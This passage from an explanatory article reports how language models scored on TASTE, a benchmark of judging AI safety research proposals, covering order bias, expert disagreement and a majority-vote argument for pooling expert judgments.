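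The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to the 50% expected from guessing, although those two were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

The models had some identifiable biases. Changing the order of the two proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, so part of its deficit may be easy to fix.

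Most models did better with the researchers' scoring instructions than without them. Adding examples of researchers' preferences helped only some models. The explanations suggest why, since models often looked for simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such a rule can fit the examples but be little help in judging whether the next proposal is worth doing.

The evidence is limited because, with 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. A reader of the *TASTE* post also objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More effort did raise Fable 5's score, which was 48% on its lowest setting.

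Even so, the results from TASTE and Epoch suggest that experts can pass on a judgment through training when they can write it as criteria that a grader can apply, or when events show whether it was right. Choosing a research project is harder to pass on because the reasons change with each proposal, and nobody learns how the rejected ones would have turned out. The poor results on people's preferences in Burns and colleagues' experiments suggest the same. This difficulty may be temporary, because models improve quickly at whatever developers can measure, and TASTE is a step toward measuring research judgment.

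### Experts who disagree

Low scores on tests like these may be due as much to disagreement among the experts as to weaknesses in the models, since a model can't agree with two experts when they choose differently.

| Judgment | Two experts agree | Model agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval: whose work is better | 71% | 66% (a model trained to grade) |
| TASTE: first preferences, before discussion | 53% | not reported |
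| TASTE: confident preferences, after discussion | 68% | not reported |
| TASTE: the final 92 pairs | 77% | 60% (Fable 5) |

On GDPval, the automated grader came within five points of the experts, so it had little room to improve by this measure. On TASTE, researchers at first agreed barely more often than chance. They reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and then kept only confident judgments with a large difference in scores. A more common method of measuring agreement gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. Fable 5 therefore scored 60% on the easier cases, where researchers mostly agreed, which makes its deficit harder to attribute to difficult cases.

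A model can sometimes learn from experts even when they disagree. Suppose each pair has a right choice, and each expert finds it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². An agreement rate of 53% implies that each is right about 62% of the time, and a majority of nine such experts would be right 78% of the time. A developer could train on the majority's choices and get a model with better judgment than any of the nine, as with the chess players whose errors cancelled out.

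Pooling experts' judgments works only if their errors are independent and they are trying to answer the same question. The discussions among the safety researchers showed that some had carelessly misread a proposal, which a second reader can correct. Others disagreed about whether a technique would work, and a vote can't settle that. Someone would have to run the experiments, and a developer could then train on the results instead of the researchers' opinions.
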